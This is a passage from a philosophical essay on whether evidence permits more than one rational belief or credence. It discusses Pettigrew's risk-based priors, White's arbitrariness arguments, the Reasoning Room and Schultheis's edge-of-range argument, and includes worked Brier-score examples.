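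This still leaves the case in which one person believes and another suspends judgment. To exclude it, Demircioğlu adds the premise that suspending judgment is rational if and only if the evidence supports neither the claim nor its denial. Jackson's example of reading an optician's chart makes this premise look doubtful. The top lines are clear, the bottom lines are blurred, and a letter somewhere in the middle looks like a D but might be a P. Jackson thinks you may either believe it is a D or suspend judgment. If that is right, your evidence permits the belief without requiring it.

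The added premise rules out such a case. Together with premise 1, it immediately implies that belief and suspension are never both rational on the same evidence, and a permissivist who accepts evidentialism has no reason to grant that. Demircioğlu's argument may succeed against opposite beliefs, but it doesn't establish conditional uniqueness in full. It also covers only belief, disbelief and suspension, so it doesn't affect the dispute about credences.

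Feldman advised suspending judgment when the evidence is ambiguous. That doesn't obviously help with the eye chart, where the evidence is balanced between believing and suspending. It's also unclear what the advice would mean for credences, since 0.5 is as definite as 0.6.

### How exact can the evidence be?

Schoenfield raised the question of whether it will rain in Honolulu a hundred years from now. If uniqueness holds for precise credences, exactly one credence that it will rain is rational. You could start from past rainfall, but you would have to decide which decades to count, how close to the same date the records must be, and how to allow for a changing climate. Sensible people would make these decisions differently, which is a reason to share Smith's doubt that the principles of rationality can determine a number. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021)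 makes the same objection more bluntly when he asks what could make 0.787 permissible but not 0.786.

Pettigrew gives two examples from the US presidential election of November 2020, written while several states were still counting votes. He and his friends were watching the same results, but some were nearly certain of a Biden victory and others were much less so. Analysts expected the remaining votes to favour Biden, but several of their other predictions had proved wrong in the previous 48 hours. The Democrats had also not won back the presidency after a single Republican term since 1892. It isn't obvious how to weigh these pieces of evidence against each other.

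Pettigrew's six-year-old godson had the opposite problem, since he knew little more than the three candidates' names. He could give each candidate a credence of 1/3. Or he could split his credence equally between Biden's winning and losing, then split the half for losing equally between the other two candidates, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both ways of dividing the possibilities seem available to someone who knows so little, as with length and area in the cube factory.

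A defender of uniqueness can reply that there may be a right number that nobody can find, just as there is an exact number of grains of sand on Waikiki beach. But the sand itself settles how many grains there are, and it is unclear what would settle the credence for the rain question. Defenders of uniqueness have to explain this, though the exactness objection doesn't prove permissivism.

Permissivists also often appeal to reasonable disagreement. Jurors can hear the same testimony and reach different conclusions, yet all seem reasonable. Nathan Ballantyne has doubted that such intuitions support permissivism. There is good reason for doubt, because real jurors bring different background knowledge to the trial, so uniqueness allows them to differ. Forrester's *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* lists two other replies: one juror may have made a mistake, or the one rational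 attitude may be imprecise enough to cover both opinions. The point about background knowledge has less force against the Honolulu example, where the difficulty arises even for one person with one body of evidence.

### Believing truths and avoiding errors

Kelly has a different argument for permissivism, based on William James's remark that in forming beliefs we aim both to believe truths and to avoid errors. You could believe every truth by believing everything, and avoid every error by believing nothing. Between these extremes, people might reasonably weigh the two aims differently.

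Pettigrew makes the argument precise. Suppose that being right is worth R to you, being wrong costs you W, and suspending judgment is worth 0. If the evidence makes a claim probable to degree r, the expected value of believing it is

rR − (1 − r)W

The expected value of believing is positive when r is greater than W/(R + W). Someone with R = 2 and W = 3 should believe claims with a probability above 0.6, while someone more worried about error, with R = 1 and W = 4, should wait for 0.8. If the evidence makes it 0.7 probable that the defendant is guilty, the expected value of believing this is 0.5 for the bolder juror and −0.5 for the more cautious one, so the bolder juror should believe it and the more cautious one should suspend judgment.

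That is a decent argument for permissivism about beliefs, but because it works even if evidence always fixes a single probability, it doesn't show that more than one credence is rational. Kelly, who presents the argument without fully endorsing it, thinks it works as well for credences as for beliefs. In *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, Horowitz tests this claim with two people who have the same evidence about a coming election. One cares more about believing truths and has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win. The other cares more about avoiding error and has a credence of 0.6. Could their different aims make both credences rational?

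Horowitz argues that two people with the same evidence could not rationally reach different credences just by weighing James's aims differently, if each measures accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule. Such rules can represent different trade-offs between the aims because they can differ in how heavily they penalize large errors. But under every one of them, a person with a credence of 0.7 expects 0.7 to score better than any other number, and conditionalizing on new evidence maximizes expected accuracy. If the two people started with the same prior, they should therefore end up with the same credence, however much one of them fears error. If they rationally disagree, they must have started with different rational priors, which James's aims haven't explained.

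The choice of scoring rule does matter in some unusual cases. Suppose an evil scientist is about to change your credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8 and lets you choose which. The Brier score rates the two equally. The logarithmic score, which penalises you by minus the logarithm of your credence in the true answer, slightly favours 0.6. But in ordinary disagreements about elections, nobody prevents you from keeping the credence you prefer.

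A defender of the two-aims argument could give up strictly proper scoring rules and use, for example, the plain distance between credence and outcome. But that rule would reward people for jumping to certainty even if they knew that more evidence would arrive in an hour. Another option is to conditionalize and then adjust the result. The two voters might both reach 0.65 from the evidence, and then one might adjust to 0.7 and the other to 0.6. Horowitz thinks this looks like going beyond the evidence. It also has a practical problem, because someone who adjusted after every update would end up with a credence that depended on how many instalments the evidence came in, unless they kept count and corrected for it.

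### Choosing a prior by attitude to risk

Pettigrew accepts Horowitz's objection and instead places attitudes to risk in the rule for choosing a prior. Before you have any credences, you have no probabilities with which to calculate a prior's expected score, so you need a rule for choosing one that works without probabilities.

In the early 1950s, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed rating each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with a weight of k on the best and 1 − k on the worst. A higher k means you are more willing to take risks for a good outcome.

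Apply this to a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, where lower is better. If your credence q is 0.5 or higher, the best case is that the claim is true, with a penalty of (1 − q)², and the worst is that it is false, with a penalty of q². The weighted penalty is

k(1 − q)² + (1 − k)q²

This is the expected Brier penalty from the warehouse example with k in place of p, so it equals

(k − q)² + k(1 − k)

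For credences of 0.5 or more, the penalty is lowest at q = k if k is above 0.5. If k is 0.5 or less, the penalty rises as q increases from 0.5, so it is lowest at q = 0.5. For credences below 0.5, the best and worst cases change places and the weighted penalty becomes (1 − k − q)² + k(1 − k). If k is above 0.5, this is lowest at q = 1 − k, and the minimum is the same as before. If k is 0.5 or less, the penalty falls as q increases towards 0.5.

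The rule therefore recommends a credence of 0.5 if k is at most 0.5. If k is greater than 0.5, it recommends k and 1 − k equally.

| Credence | Best-case penalty | Worst-case penalty | Weighted penalty, k = 0.4 | Weighted penalty, k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.3625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.3625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 |
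| 1.00 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.6000 | 0.2500 |

Pettigrew's own rule generalises Hurwicz's by weighting every outcome according to its rank, including those between the best and the worst. A yes-or-no question has only two outcomes, so the two rules are the same there. In Pettigrew's example, weights of 3/4 and 1/4 permit credences of 3/4 or 1/4, as in the table. Pettigrew's blog post *How permissive is rationality?* (2021) states the two-outcome result for all strictly proper measures, not just the Brier score.

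With three possibilities, the rules recommend different credences. If you give weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the best, middle and worst outcomes, Pettigrew's rule recommends credences of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, assigned to the possibilities in any order. Hurwicz's rule, with a weight of 1/2 on the best case, recommends 1/2 for one possibility and 1/4 for each of the others.

If rationality permits different attitudes to risk, it permits different people to have different priors. It also often gives a single person a choice of priors, since anyone with k above 0.5 may start out favoring either answer. Pettigrew then has everyone update by conditionalization, so most of these differences remain after the evidence comes in.

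He lets you use the rule only once, to choose all your priors together. Otherwise, someone with k = 0.75 could choose a credence of 0.25 in a claim and then, separately, a credence of 0.25 in its denial. Those credences are incoherent. Whether or not the claim is true, their combined Brier penalty is 0.625, while credences of 0.5 in each would have a combined penalty of 0.5.

The warehouse case shows how much this rule can permit. Suppose that the model and the overseer used it to choose their priors, treating the owner's guilt as a bare yes-or-no question, and that they agree on a likelihood ratio of 6. If the model's weight on the best case is 0.8, it may start with a credence of 0.2 and end at 0.6. If the overseer's weight is 0.9, the overseer may start at 0.1 and end at 0.4. So both credences can be rational on Pettigrew's account. But the model may also start at 0.8 and, given the same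 file, end at 0.96. The rule treats a claim and its denial alike, so nothing about warehouses, owners or insurance favours one starting point over the other. This may be too permissive for a permissivist who hoped to defend the model's 0.6 as one of a few sensible readings of the file.

Pettigrew thinks that some attitudes to risk are probably too extreme to be rational. Suppose one option is worth 1,000,000 in one of three possible worlds and nothing in the other two, and another is worth 999,998 in all three. Preferring the gamble seems irrational, but someone who gives enough weight to the best case will prefer it. Pettigrew knows of no argument that shows exactly where the limit is.

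### Where a permitted range would end

Moderate permissivists think evidence often permits more than one credence but rules out many others. Horowitz objects that they can't explain what is good about the credences inside the range. Suppose the evidence permits any credence from 0.6 to 0.8. Someone whose credence is 0.8 expects the forbidden credence 0.81 to be more accurate than the permitted credence 0.7. Under the Brier score, the expected extra penalty compared with keeping 0.8 is (0.8 − 0.81)² = 0.0001 for 0.81 and (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 for 0.7, a hundred times as much. If rationality is valuable because it leads to accuracy, it seems odd to permit 0.7 and forbid 0.81.

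*How permissive is rationality?* replies that every credence outside the range has a defect that no credence inside it has. Everyone whose credence is in the range expects 0.8 to be more accurate than 0.81, or any other credence above 0.8, because 0.8 is closer to their own. For the same reason, they all expect 0.6 to be more accurate than any credence below it. No permitted credence has this defect, since whoever holds it expects it to be the most accurate.

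This is a neat answer to Horowitz, but it assumes the range. Someone who asks what is so good about the credences from 0.6 to 0.8 won't be satisfied to hear that each has high expected accuracy according to the others. Pettigrew concedes the point and adds that uniqueness has the same problem if its defenders can say only that the one rational credence has the highest expected accuracy according to itself.

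Pettigrew also suggests that rational credences guarantee a minimum level of accuracy. Any credence from 0.4 to 0.6 has a Brier penalty of at most 0.36, whatever happens, and any credence outside that range risks a higher one. That gives the range a clear purpose, but a rule of this kind always produces a range centred on 0.5, so it couldn't explain a range from 0.6 to 0.8.

Forrester argues that permissivists must explain why some evidence permits several attitudes and other evidence only one, why a given range ends where it does, and why some ranges, if any, include every possible attitude. Forrester also applies the permissivists' exactness objection to their own view. They say that a thin file contains too little information to determine one exact credence, but if the file permits exactly the credences from 0.6 to 0.8, it must contain enough information to determine two exact endpoints.

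Subjective Bayesians have a principled answer, since they permit any coherent prior, but Forrester rejects it because it implies that people who expect emeralds to be grue are rational. Permissivists who appeal to standards or attitudes to risk can avoid that result only by limiting which ones are permissible, and they must then explain those limits. In the warehouse example, if k may be at most 0.8, the permitted priors run from 0.2 to 0.8 and the permitted credences after reading the file run from 0.6 to 0.96. The overseer's credence of 0.4 is then irrational, but it is rational if k may be as high as 0.9. We can't use Pettigrew's theory to tell whether the overseer has made a mistake until someone specifies how much risk is too much.

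A natural response is that the range of permissible credences has blurred edges, so there is no sharp line to explain. Forrester rejects this on the principle that if one option is clearly permissible and another is only borderline, you should take the clearly permissible one. You then shouldn't have a borderline credence, and the range would have a sharp edge after all. But the principle would also rule out borderline permissions everywhere else, including in how late a guest may politely stay at a dinner party, and Forrester accepts this. It seems more plausible that there is some reason to prefer the clearly permissible option, but that this reason doesn't make every borderline option impermissible.

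Perhaps instead the range of rational credences has exact limits that nobody can locate. Forrester replies that if ignorance can explain why the limits seem vague, it can also explain why there seems to be a range. There might be a single rational credence, and we might not know which of several nearby numbers it is. This is a good reply to permissivists who rely on ignorance, and it is simpler than their view.

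Forrester goes too far, though, in saying that defenders of uniqueness have no explanatory burden. If 0.7 is the only rational credence on some evidence, they have to explain why 0.700001 is irrational, just as permissivists have to explain why a range of rational credences stops at 0.8. Only permissivists have to explain why some evidence is permissive and other evidence isn't, but they have at least part of an answer, because some claims have known chances and others don't.

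## The objection that a permitted belief is arbitrary

Wherever the limits of a permitted range lie, someone within it has to hold one particular credence. If the others would be just as rational, it's hard to see what besides luck or taste could settle the choice. Roger White's 2005 paper developed this suspicion into several arguments, which permissivists have been answering ever since.

The best known involves two pills. You have no evidence about some claim. One pill would make you believe it and the other would make you disbelieve it. You take one at random and end up believing the claim. If you remember how you got the belief, you will see that the claim is no more likely to be true than false, and you should give the belief up. White thinks a permissivist is in the same situation even without the pills:

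1. You can't rationally believe a claim while regarding it as no more likely to be true than false.
2. If you know that a random pill gave you the belief, you must regard the claim that way.
3. If you think your evidence permits both belief and disbelief, you must also regard the claim that way, because your reasoning could just as rationally have gone the other way.
4. So you can't rationally believe a claim while thinking that your evidence also permits disbelieving it.

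If this is right, carefully weighing such evidence is no more likely to lead to the truth than swallowing a pill. Almost all the replies target premise 3.

Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, restates the case with pills that produce credences of 0.2 and 0.6, both of which the evidence permits. Someone with a credence of 0.6 doesn't think the claim is as likely to be false as true, so the charge of incoherence no longer applies. The objection is now that they have no good reason to hold 0.6 rather than 0.2.

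Simpson adds a bet that returns $2 for every $1 staked if the claim is true. With a credence of 0.6, you expect to gain 20 cents per dollar staked, and with a credence of 0.2, you expect to lose 60 cents. Simpson finds it hard to see how someone who holds 0.6 and thinks 0.2 equally rational could decide whether to bet. But thinking that 0.2 is a rational credence is different from having it. If your credence is 0.6, you still expect to gain from the bet, whatever you think of people who would decline it. The example is a problem only if you have no reason to favour your own credence, so the permissivist needs to say what that reason is.

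David Enoch suggests that one credence is the most rational but some others are good enough. Simpson replies that if you can see why your credence is better supported than someone else's, you can also see a fault in theirs, and then it is unclear why you should call their credence permissible.

### Trusting your own standards

Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) gives the most influential answer. People have different epistemic standards, which are ways of getting from evidence to beliefs or credences, and part of having a standard is expecting it to lead you towards the truth. Several standards are rational, but you expect your own to be the most accurate.

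This gives you a reason to refuse either kind of pill that White might have in mind. A pill that changed your belief but not your standards could give you a belief that your standards count against. A pill that changed your standards too would remove the conflict, but before taking it you would expect the new standards to be less accurate than your present ones.

The Brier score can measure how much accuracy you would expect to lose by taking a pill that picks your credence at random. Suppose your standards lead to either 0.2 or 0.6, and the pill is equally likely to give you either one. Half the time, it gives you the credence you would have reached by reasoning. The other half, it gives you one that is 0.4 away, which adds (0.4)² = 0.16 to your expected penalty. On average, the pill raises your expected penalty by 0.08 compared with reasoning for yourself.

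But why trust your standards rather than somebody else's, if theirs are just as rational? Schoenfield admits that you have no reason independent of your standards, but points out that a defender of uniqueness has none either. Someone who thinks their standards are the only rational ones must also rely on those standards to defend them.

Simpson objects that this moves the arbitrariness from beliefs to standards. If you can judge other people's standards only by your own, and yours imply that mine are less accurate, then you can see something wrong with mine. It would be natural to blame me for using them, and Simpson thinks nobody can be to blame for doing what is permissible. This seems too quick, because you can see the supposed fault only by using your standards, which I don't have, and people are often blameless for faults they have no way to detect.

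Smith reports a better objection from David Christensen. If you think that I have responded rationally to the same evidence as you, but that my belief is less likely to be accurate, you seem to be claiming a route to accuracy other than responding rationally to evidence, which is a strange thing to claim. Smith adds that Schoenfield's view leaves no room for doubting your own standards, since a rational standard always comes out best when you use it to assess itself. But people can surely be wrong about which standards are reliable, just as they can about anything else.

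Permissivists about credences can't avoid Christensen's objection just by rejecting Schoenfield's account of standards. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, they must still expect any rival credence that they call rational to be less accurate than their own. Someone with a credence of 0.6 can easily accept this when the rival credence is 0.59, which adds only 0.0001 to the expected penalty, but it is much harder to accept when the rival is 0.2.

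Simpson proposes that a standard's accuracy depends partly on the abilities of the person using it. Someone good at statistics and someone good at detecting lies might each do best with a different standard, and neither would have to consider the other's standard inferior. Laura Callahan suggests instead that when evidence is unclear, committing yourself to being a more cautious or more trusting thinker can give you an extra reason to think that way. Simpson's proposal seems more promising because it connects the choice of standard to accuracy, whereas it is doubtful that a commitment could make a belief more likely to be true.

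### Two graduate schools

White's next argument is about where standards come from. A student already has all the evidence about some philosophical claim but doesn't know what to make of it. At MIT she would learn standards on which the evidence supports the claim, and at Berkeley she would learn standards on which it supports the claim's denial. If both sets of standards are rational, then as soon as she enrols at MIT she knows that she will rationally believe the claim in a few years, so she might as well believe it now. That would be absurd, and White concludes that she would be no better placed to believe it after graduating.

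The case resembles a real one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it.

White's argument relies on something like the principle that if you know you will rationally hold an attitude later, without having lost any information, you should hold it now. Bas van Fraassen introduced a version of it, called Reflection, in 1984. The principle is attractive because your later self will know at least as much as you do now, so you can treat your later self as an expert.

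Schoenfield replies that permissivists have independent grounds for restricting Reflection. An atheist may accept that the local priest is rational and knows far more about the Bible, yet not defer to the priest about whether Jesus performed miracles, because they weigh evidence differently. For the same reason, you need not defer to a later self who has different standards. Schoenfield therefore limits Reflection to cases in which your standards stay the same, so it doesn't apply to the student, whose standards change.

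That explains why the student shouldn't believe the claim yet, but it leaves her in an odd position once she has graduated. As Schoenfield acknowledges, the advice amounts to refusing a pill that would change your standards but not worrying if you find out that you have already taken one. The defence of this advice begins with a different case, in which you solve a logic problem and then learn that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to slip you a drug that ruins people's reasoning. You should clearly become less confident. The reason could be that, leaving aside your reasoning about the problem, there is a substantial chance that your answer is irrational, or it could be that there is a substantial chance that your answer is false.

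The graduate faces only the risk of falsehood, since both schools teach rational standards. Schoenfield argues that this risk alone can't require less confidence, because it would then rule out belief in every permissive case. Even a perfect reasoner thinking alone in a cave about whether God exists would have to give up the resulting belief if the evidence permitted either answer. This is a fair defence for someone who already accepts permissivism, as Schoenfield does at that point in the argument. But White could just as well maintain that the risk of falsehood is enough to require less confidence, and conclude that there are no permissive cases, or at least none that a reasoner can knowingly be in.

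Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, give a simpler reply. They distinguish the student, who is still choosing between the schools, from two graduates, one from each school, who have never heard of the other school's standards. The student knows what both schools teach, so she has more evidence than the graduates do. She may have to suspend judgment even though each graduate rationally believes what they were taught to infer. White's intuition about her therefore doesn't rule out that the graduates' case is permissive.

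Even if uniqueness is true, chance influences what people believe, because it determines what evidence they have. So uniqueness would not remove the influence of chance, which can still seem disturbing when the graduates' beliefs depend on where they happened to enrol. Titelbaum and Kopec describe two colleges that present different selections of facts about evolution. One selection makes it rational to accept the theory, and the other makes it rational to reject it. A student's belief will depend on which college they chose, even if there is only one rational response to each selection. White himself is not troubled that he learned Hume's year of birth from a book opened at random.

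White sees a difference, because evidence usually points towards the truth, whereas in a permissive case we should expect opinion to split about evenly, leaving about half of the people wrong. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that standards may usually be reliable too, at least for everyday questions, since evolution and culture have had a long time to weed out bad ones. They also doubt that evidence is as trustworthy as White assumes. Until quite recently, nearly everything people could observe misled them about how very small particles behave.

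### The juror near the threshold

White's juror is convinced that a defendant is guilty but thinks that the range of permitted credences includes some low enough to justify acquittal. Suppose a vote to convict requires a credence of at least 0.9, the range runs from 0.85 to 0.95, and the juror's credence is 0.92. A credence of 0.87 would have been just as rational, and the juror would then have had to vote not guilty. According to White, the juror must either accept that it is appropriate to "vote against one's convictions" or give up the permissive view.

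A permissivist can say that the juror should vote on the credence the juror has. The credence of 0.87 would justify acquittal only for someone who held it. White gives an example in which a dangerous animal is chasing you and you reach a fork in the road, where one path leads home and the other over a cliff. If you believe the left path is safe, you should take it, even if you could rationally have believed that the right path was safe instead. It would be reckless to take the path you expect to kill you.

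The trial is harder, because the juror would be helping to punish someone while admitting that a fully rational person with the same evidence would acquit. Perhaps that is a reason to acquit. If "reasonable doubt" means any doubt that a reasonable person could have on the evidence, the juror at 0.92 should vote not guilty. But the reason would be the legal standard for conviction, and the juror could keep the credence of 0.92. So the example may show that we should be careful about acting on a credence in a permissive case, without showing that such cases don't exist.

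### Staying put when new evidence arrives

White also argues that permissivism would let people ignore evidence. Suppose you have a credence of 0.6 in a claim, a friend with the same evidence has 0.5, and you both think either credence is rational. You both then get new evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Your friend's odds rise from 1 to 1.5, a credence of 0.6. Yours should rise from 1.5 to 2.25, a credence of about 0.69. But 0.6 is now rational for your friend, and you could rationally have started at 0.5, so permissivism seems to let you stay at 0.6.

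Bayesians answer that you and your friend started with different priors. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that White's question confuses differences between people with choices by one person. Even if both priors are rational, yours commits you to 0.69, while 0.6 follows from your friend's. If you stayed at 0.6, you would be treating relevant evidence as irrelevant or replacing your prior with your friend's.

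Before the evidence arrived, you would also have expected that, if it did arrive, staying at 0.6 would make you less accurate, increasing your squared error by an average of (0.69 − 0.6)², or about 0.009.

This answers the argument as an objection to differences between people, but it doesn't explain why you should still reason from your earlier prior. Philosophers such as Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have asked what could require a person's attitudes at different times to fit together, if not that the evidence at each time permits only one attitude. Defenders of uniqueness can simply reply that it does. Permissivists have to treat consistency over time as a separate requirement. Those who think one person may freely switch among permitted credences can't appeal to that requirement, and White's argument seems to succeed against them.

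### Ten methods that are each right nine times in ten

Premise 3 of the pill argument assumes that if rational reasoning can lead to either answer, it is no better than a coin toss. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, try to refute this with a case they call the Reasoning Room. Ten people have the same evidence but different methods of reasoning about it. For each of a long series of hypotheses, nine of them reach one conclusion and the tenth reaches the opposite, and the nine are always right. Nobody can predict who will disagree with the rest, but over time each person does so equally often, so each person's method is right 90% of the time.

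If you are in the room and your reasoning favours the hypothesis, Titelbaum and Kopec think you may believe it, even though you are certain that somebody else there has reached the opposite conclusion and is equally entitled to it. Your method gives you a 90% chance of being right, whereas a pill that gave you a belief at random would give you a 50% chance. They compare the people in the room to research groups that forecast the climate, which analyse much the same data in different ways and may be about equally reliable in the long run.

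Things change if you pick one of the other nine people at random and find that this person disagrees with you. In the version with credences, your reasoning has led you to 0.9 and theirs has led them to 0.1. If the hypothesis is true, you are in the majority and only one of the other nine disagrees with you, so the chance of picking a dissenter was 1/9. If it is false, you are the odd one out and the chance was 1. By Bayes' theorem, your new credence should be

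(1/9 × 0.9) / (1/9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5

If the person agrees with you instead, your credence should go to 1, because nobody would agree with you if you were the dissenter. Before you ask, you have a 0.2 chance of meeting disagreement and a 0.8 chance of meeting agreement, so your expected credence afterwards is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. Your current credence of 0.9 already takes into account that there is a dissenter. Learning that a randomly chosen person disagrees with you is new evidence, because it makes it much more likely that you are the dissenter.

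Smith thinks the pill argument returns at this point. If you and I use different methods that we know to be equally reliable, and find that they give opposite answers, we should both suspend judgment. Permissivism seems to imply that we may instead keep our beliefs, which contradicts this. But the Reasoning Room suggests how a permissivist can avoid the contradiction. Each of us was rational to hold a belief on the original evidence, and we now have more evidence, which calls for suspending judgment. A permissivist doesn't have to say that a case stays permissive after the people in it learn that they disagree.

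A defender of uniqueness can instead say that the ten people in the room don't have the same total evidence. You know that your own reasoning favoured the hypothesis, and the others don't. Since your reasoning is right 90% of the time, that fact is good evidence, much like a reading from a reliable instrument.

Titelbaum and Kopec object to counting your own judgment of the evidence as further evidence. Suppose the original evidence counted against the hypothesis, but you misjudged it as support. Your misjudgment would then be new evidence that made your mistaken belief rational, which looks like bootstrapping. They also say that nobody would cite their own judgment as part of the evidence for a conclusion.

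The objection is weaker than it looks, because its calculation uses your verdict as evidence. The chances of 1/9 and 1 are correct only given that your reasoning favoured the hypothesis. It would also be strange if another person's verdict could move your credence from 0.9 to 0.5 while your own verdict, reached by an equally reliable method, had no effect. So the room example probably doesn't refute uniqueness, but it shows that reasoning can be reliable even when equally reliable people reach opposite conclusions, which is enough to undermine premise 3.

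The instrument account also has a drawback. If people's own conclusions are part of their evidence, two scientists with the same data no longer have the same total evidence once they draw different conclusions from it. Uniqueness would then be compatible with most of the disagreements that its defenders wanted to criticise.

### Permissive cases that nobody inside can recognise

Unacknowledged permissivists, such as Smith and Stewart Cohen, can accept premise 3 and deny that it threatens their view. White's pill argument applies only to people who think their own evidence permits a rival attitude, and Smith and Cohen agree that such people can't rationally keep their current attitude.

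White objects that this is self-defeating, because it would be hard to have rational confidence in permissivism if nobody could identify a permissive case. Smith replies that outsiders with different evidence can still identify one.

Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a harder question for permissivists, who usually support their view with examples such as juries and palaeontologists. If you can tell in a philosophy seminar that a jury's evidence is permissive, what stops you from knowing it when you are on the jury? You could notice that one reasonable way of balancing simplicity against explanatory power leads to a high credence in guilt and another to a low one, and conclude that the evidence permits both.

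Smith would answer that nothing prevents you from noticing this, but once you do, your evidence has changed and the case is no longer permissive for you. That is consistent, though it makes permissive cases rather fragile. It also conflicts with Titelbaum and Kopec's reading of the Reasoning Room. Cohen claims that simply recognising a rival rational credence puts pressure on you to move towards it, but in the room you recognise one from the start and have no reason to move from 0.9. Cohen's claim is therefore too strong if the ten people have the same relevant evidence. If their verdicts give them different evidence, the rival credence isn't a response to your evidence, so the room is not a counterexample.

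### Credences at the edge of the range

Schultheis argues against permissivism without comparing reasoning to chance. Matt is a juror whose evidence permits any credence in guilt from 0.3 to 0.7, and his own credence is 0.3. He knows that the evidence permits a range of credences, but he can't tell exactly where the range ends, just as he couldn't tell the height of a distant tree to the nearest inch. Suppose he thinks that the lower limit might be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

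| Possible lower limit | Is 0.3 permissible? | Is 0.4 permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | No | Yes |

In Schultheis's terms, 0.4 weakly dominates 0.3, because it is permissible in every possibility in which 0.3 is, and in one more. Schultheis thinks it is irrational to hold a credence that might be impermissible when you know of a safer one. So Matt can't rationally have a credence of 0.3, although we began by supposing that he could. The same reasoning applies to the upper limit, and to any other range with a safe middle.

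The argument doesn't affect extreme subjective Bayesians, because on their view the range of permitted credences has no edge. It doesn't affect uniqueness either. If there is only one rational credence and Matt knows only roughly what it is, he has no safe choice, because he can't be sure that any particular credence is rational.

Schultheis allows that expecting 0.3 to be the most accurate credence may be a good reason for Matt to stay there when he is sure that 0.3 is rational, but not when he has doubts. Suppose Jill is highly confident that her favourite basketball team will win the championship, and a trusted friend tells her that she always overestimates the chances of good outcomes. It would be dogmatic of her to reply that she expects her credence to be accurate anyway. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Jill has been given evidence of a bias, while Matt is only unsure which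 credences are rational.

Matt might instead assume that his credence is near the middle of the permissible range and that the range runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. But his fellow juror Abby, whose credence is 0.7, could use the same method to conclude that the range runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. Anyone who knows that permissible credences can lie near an edge of the range also knows that this method can't be trusted.

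In *Uniqueness and Modesty*, Bradley (2021) leans towards uniqueness but still thinks that Schultheis's argument fails. The argument requires Matt to be certain that credences in the middle are permissible but uncertain about those at the edge. Bradley argues that he should be certain about both or neither. If Matt has direct enough access to the principles of rationality to be certain about 0.5, he should be able to find the edges too. If he lacks such access, he should allow that he might have misjudged the evidence entirely, perhaps because of a drug whose effects he can't detect. Then he can't be certain that even 0.5 is permissible. Bradley prefers this second, more modest view.

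Modesty alone isn't enough to answer Schultheis. Suppose Matt also thinks the permissible range might be 0.8 to 0.9. He is no longer certain that 0.4 is permissible, but it still weakly dominates 0.3, because neither is permissible if that is the range. To avoid this, he must also allow that 0.3 might be permissible and 0.4 not, for example because the range is 0.1 to 0.35. Someone as modest as Bradley recommends would presumably do so, and then nothing dominates 0.3.

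Schultheis could fall back on the principle that you should adopt the credence most likely to be rational. Matt would still have to give up the edge credence of 0.3, since 0.4 is more likely to be permissible. But the principle gives the wrong result in other cases. Suppose you accept uniqueness and think there is a 40% chance that the rational credence is 0.1, a 30% chance that it is 0.8 and a 30% chance that it is 0.9. Under the principle, you should adopt 0.1, even though you think there is a 60% chance that the evidence strongly favours the claim. Unless there is a better principle for cases of uncertainty, Bradley's reply succeeds.

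### How far the arguments reach

White stated the pill and school arguments in terms of belief and disbelief, but most of the five arguments can be adapted to credences. A bigger difference between them is that some threaten the view that different people may respond differently to the same evidence, while others threaten only the view that one person may choose between responses.

| Argument | Credences as well as beliefs? | Differences between people as well as one person's choices? |
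|---|---|---|
| Pills | Yes, but the charge changes from incoherence to arbitrariness | Only if people who think a rival attitude rational have no reason to favour their own |
| Graduate schools | Yes; the schools could teach students to reach 0.8 and 0.2 | Yes; it is about people with different standards |
| Juror near the threshold | Yes; it depends on them | Only if a juror should take other people's permissible doubts into account |
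| New evidence | Yes | No; each person's own prior requires an update |
| Edge of the range | Yes; for beliefs, being sure only that suspending judgment is rational would rule out believing | Only with a further premise about standards |

The edge argument needs the further premise because, on the interpersonal view, 0.4 may be rational for Abby and irrational for Matt. If Matt's standards lead to 0.3, he would have to depart from them to move to 0.4, so 0.4 isn't obviously the safer option. Schultheis therefore has to add that Matt loses his reason to follow his standards once he doubts that they are rational. The example of Jill is meant to show this.

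## What a verdict of "rational" is worth to those who rely on it

The arguments about pills, graduate schools and jurors concern people working out what to believe, but people also judge each other's beliefs, for example by telling someone not to be stupid or praising a friend's healthy scepticism about herbal remedies. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, treat the usefulness of this habit as evidence for uniqueness. They argue against the view that different people can rationally believe different things on the same evidence, because permissivists had objected that White's arguments show at most that one person can't choose among several rational views.

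### Trusting people without checking their record

Dogramaci and Horowitz assume that calling beliefs rational or irrational gets us something we want besides rationality itself, and they ask what it is. It can't just be consistency, because a conspiracy theory may be completely consistent and we still criticise its believers. Truth is a better candidate, since we act on our own beliefs and learn much of what we know from other people. But the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant whose visions are very reliable, although he has no idea that they are. Many philosophers call his beliefs irrational, which would seem pointless if we only wanted other people to be reliable.

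The proposed solution is that rational people share one set of reliable rules for forming beliefs from evidence. When such a person tells you what they believe, they are telling you what you would have concluded from their evidence. Dogramaci and Horowitz call this person your epistemic surrogate. If a surrogate walks down the hall and reports that Bob is in his office, that is about as good as looking for yourself. Before relying on the clairvoyant, you would have to check how often his visions had been right, which might take as long as finding Bob yourself.

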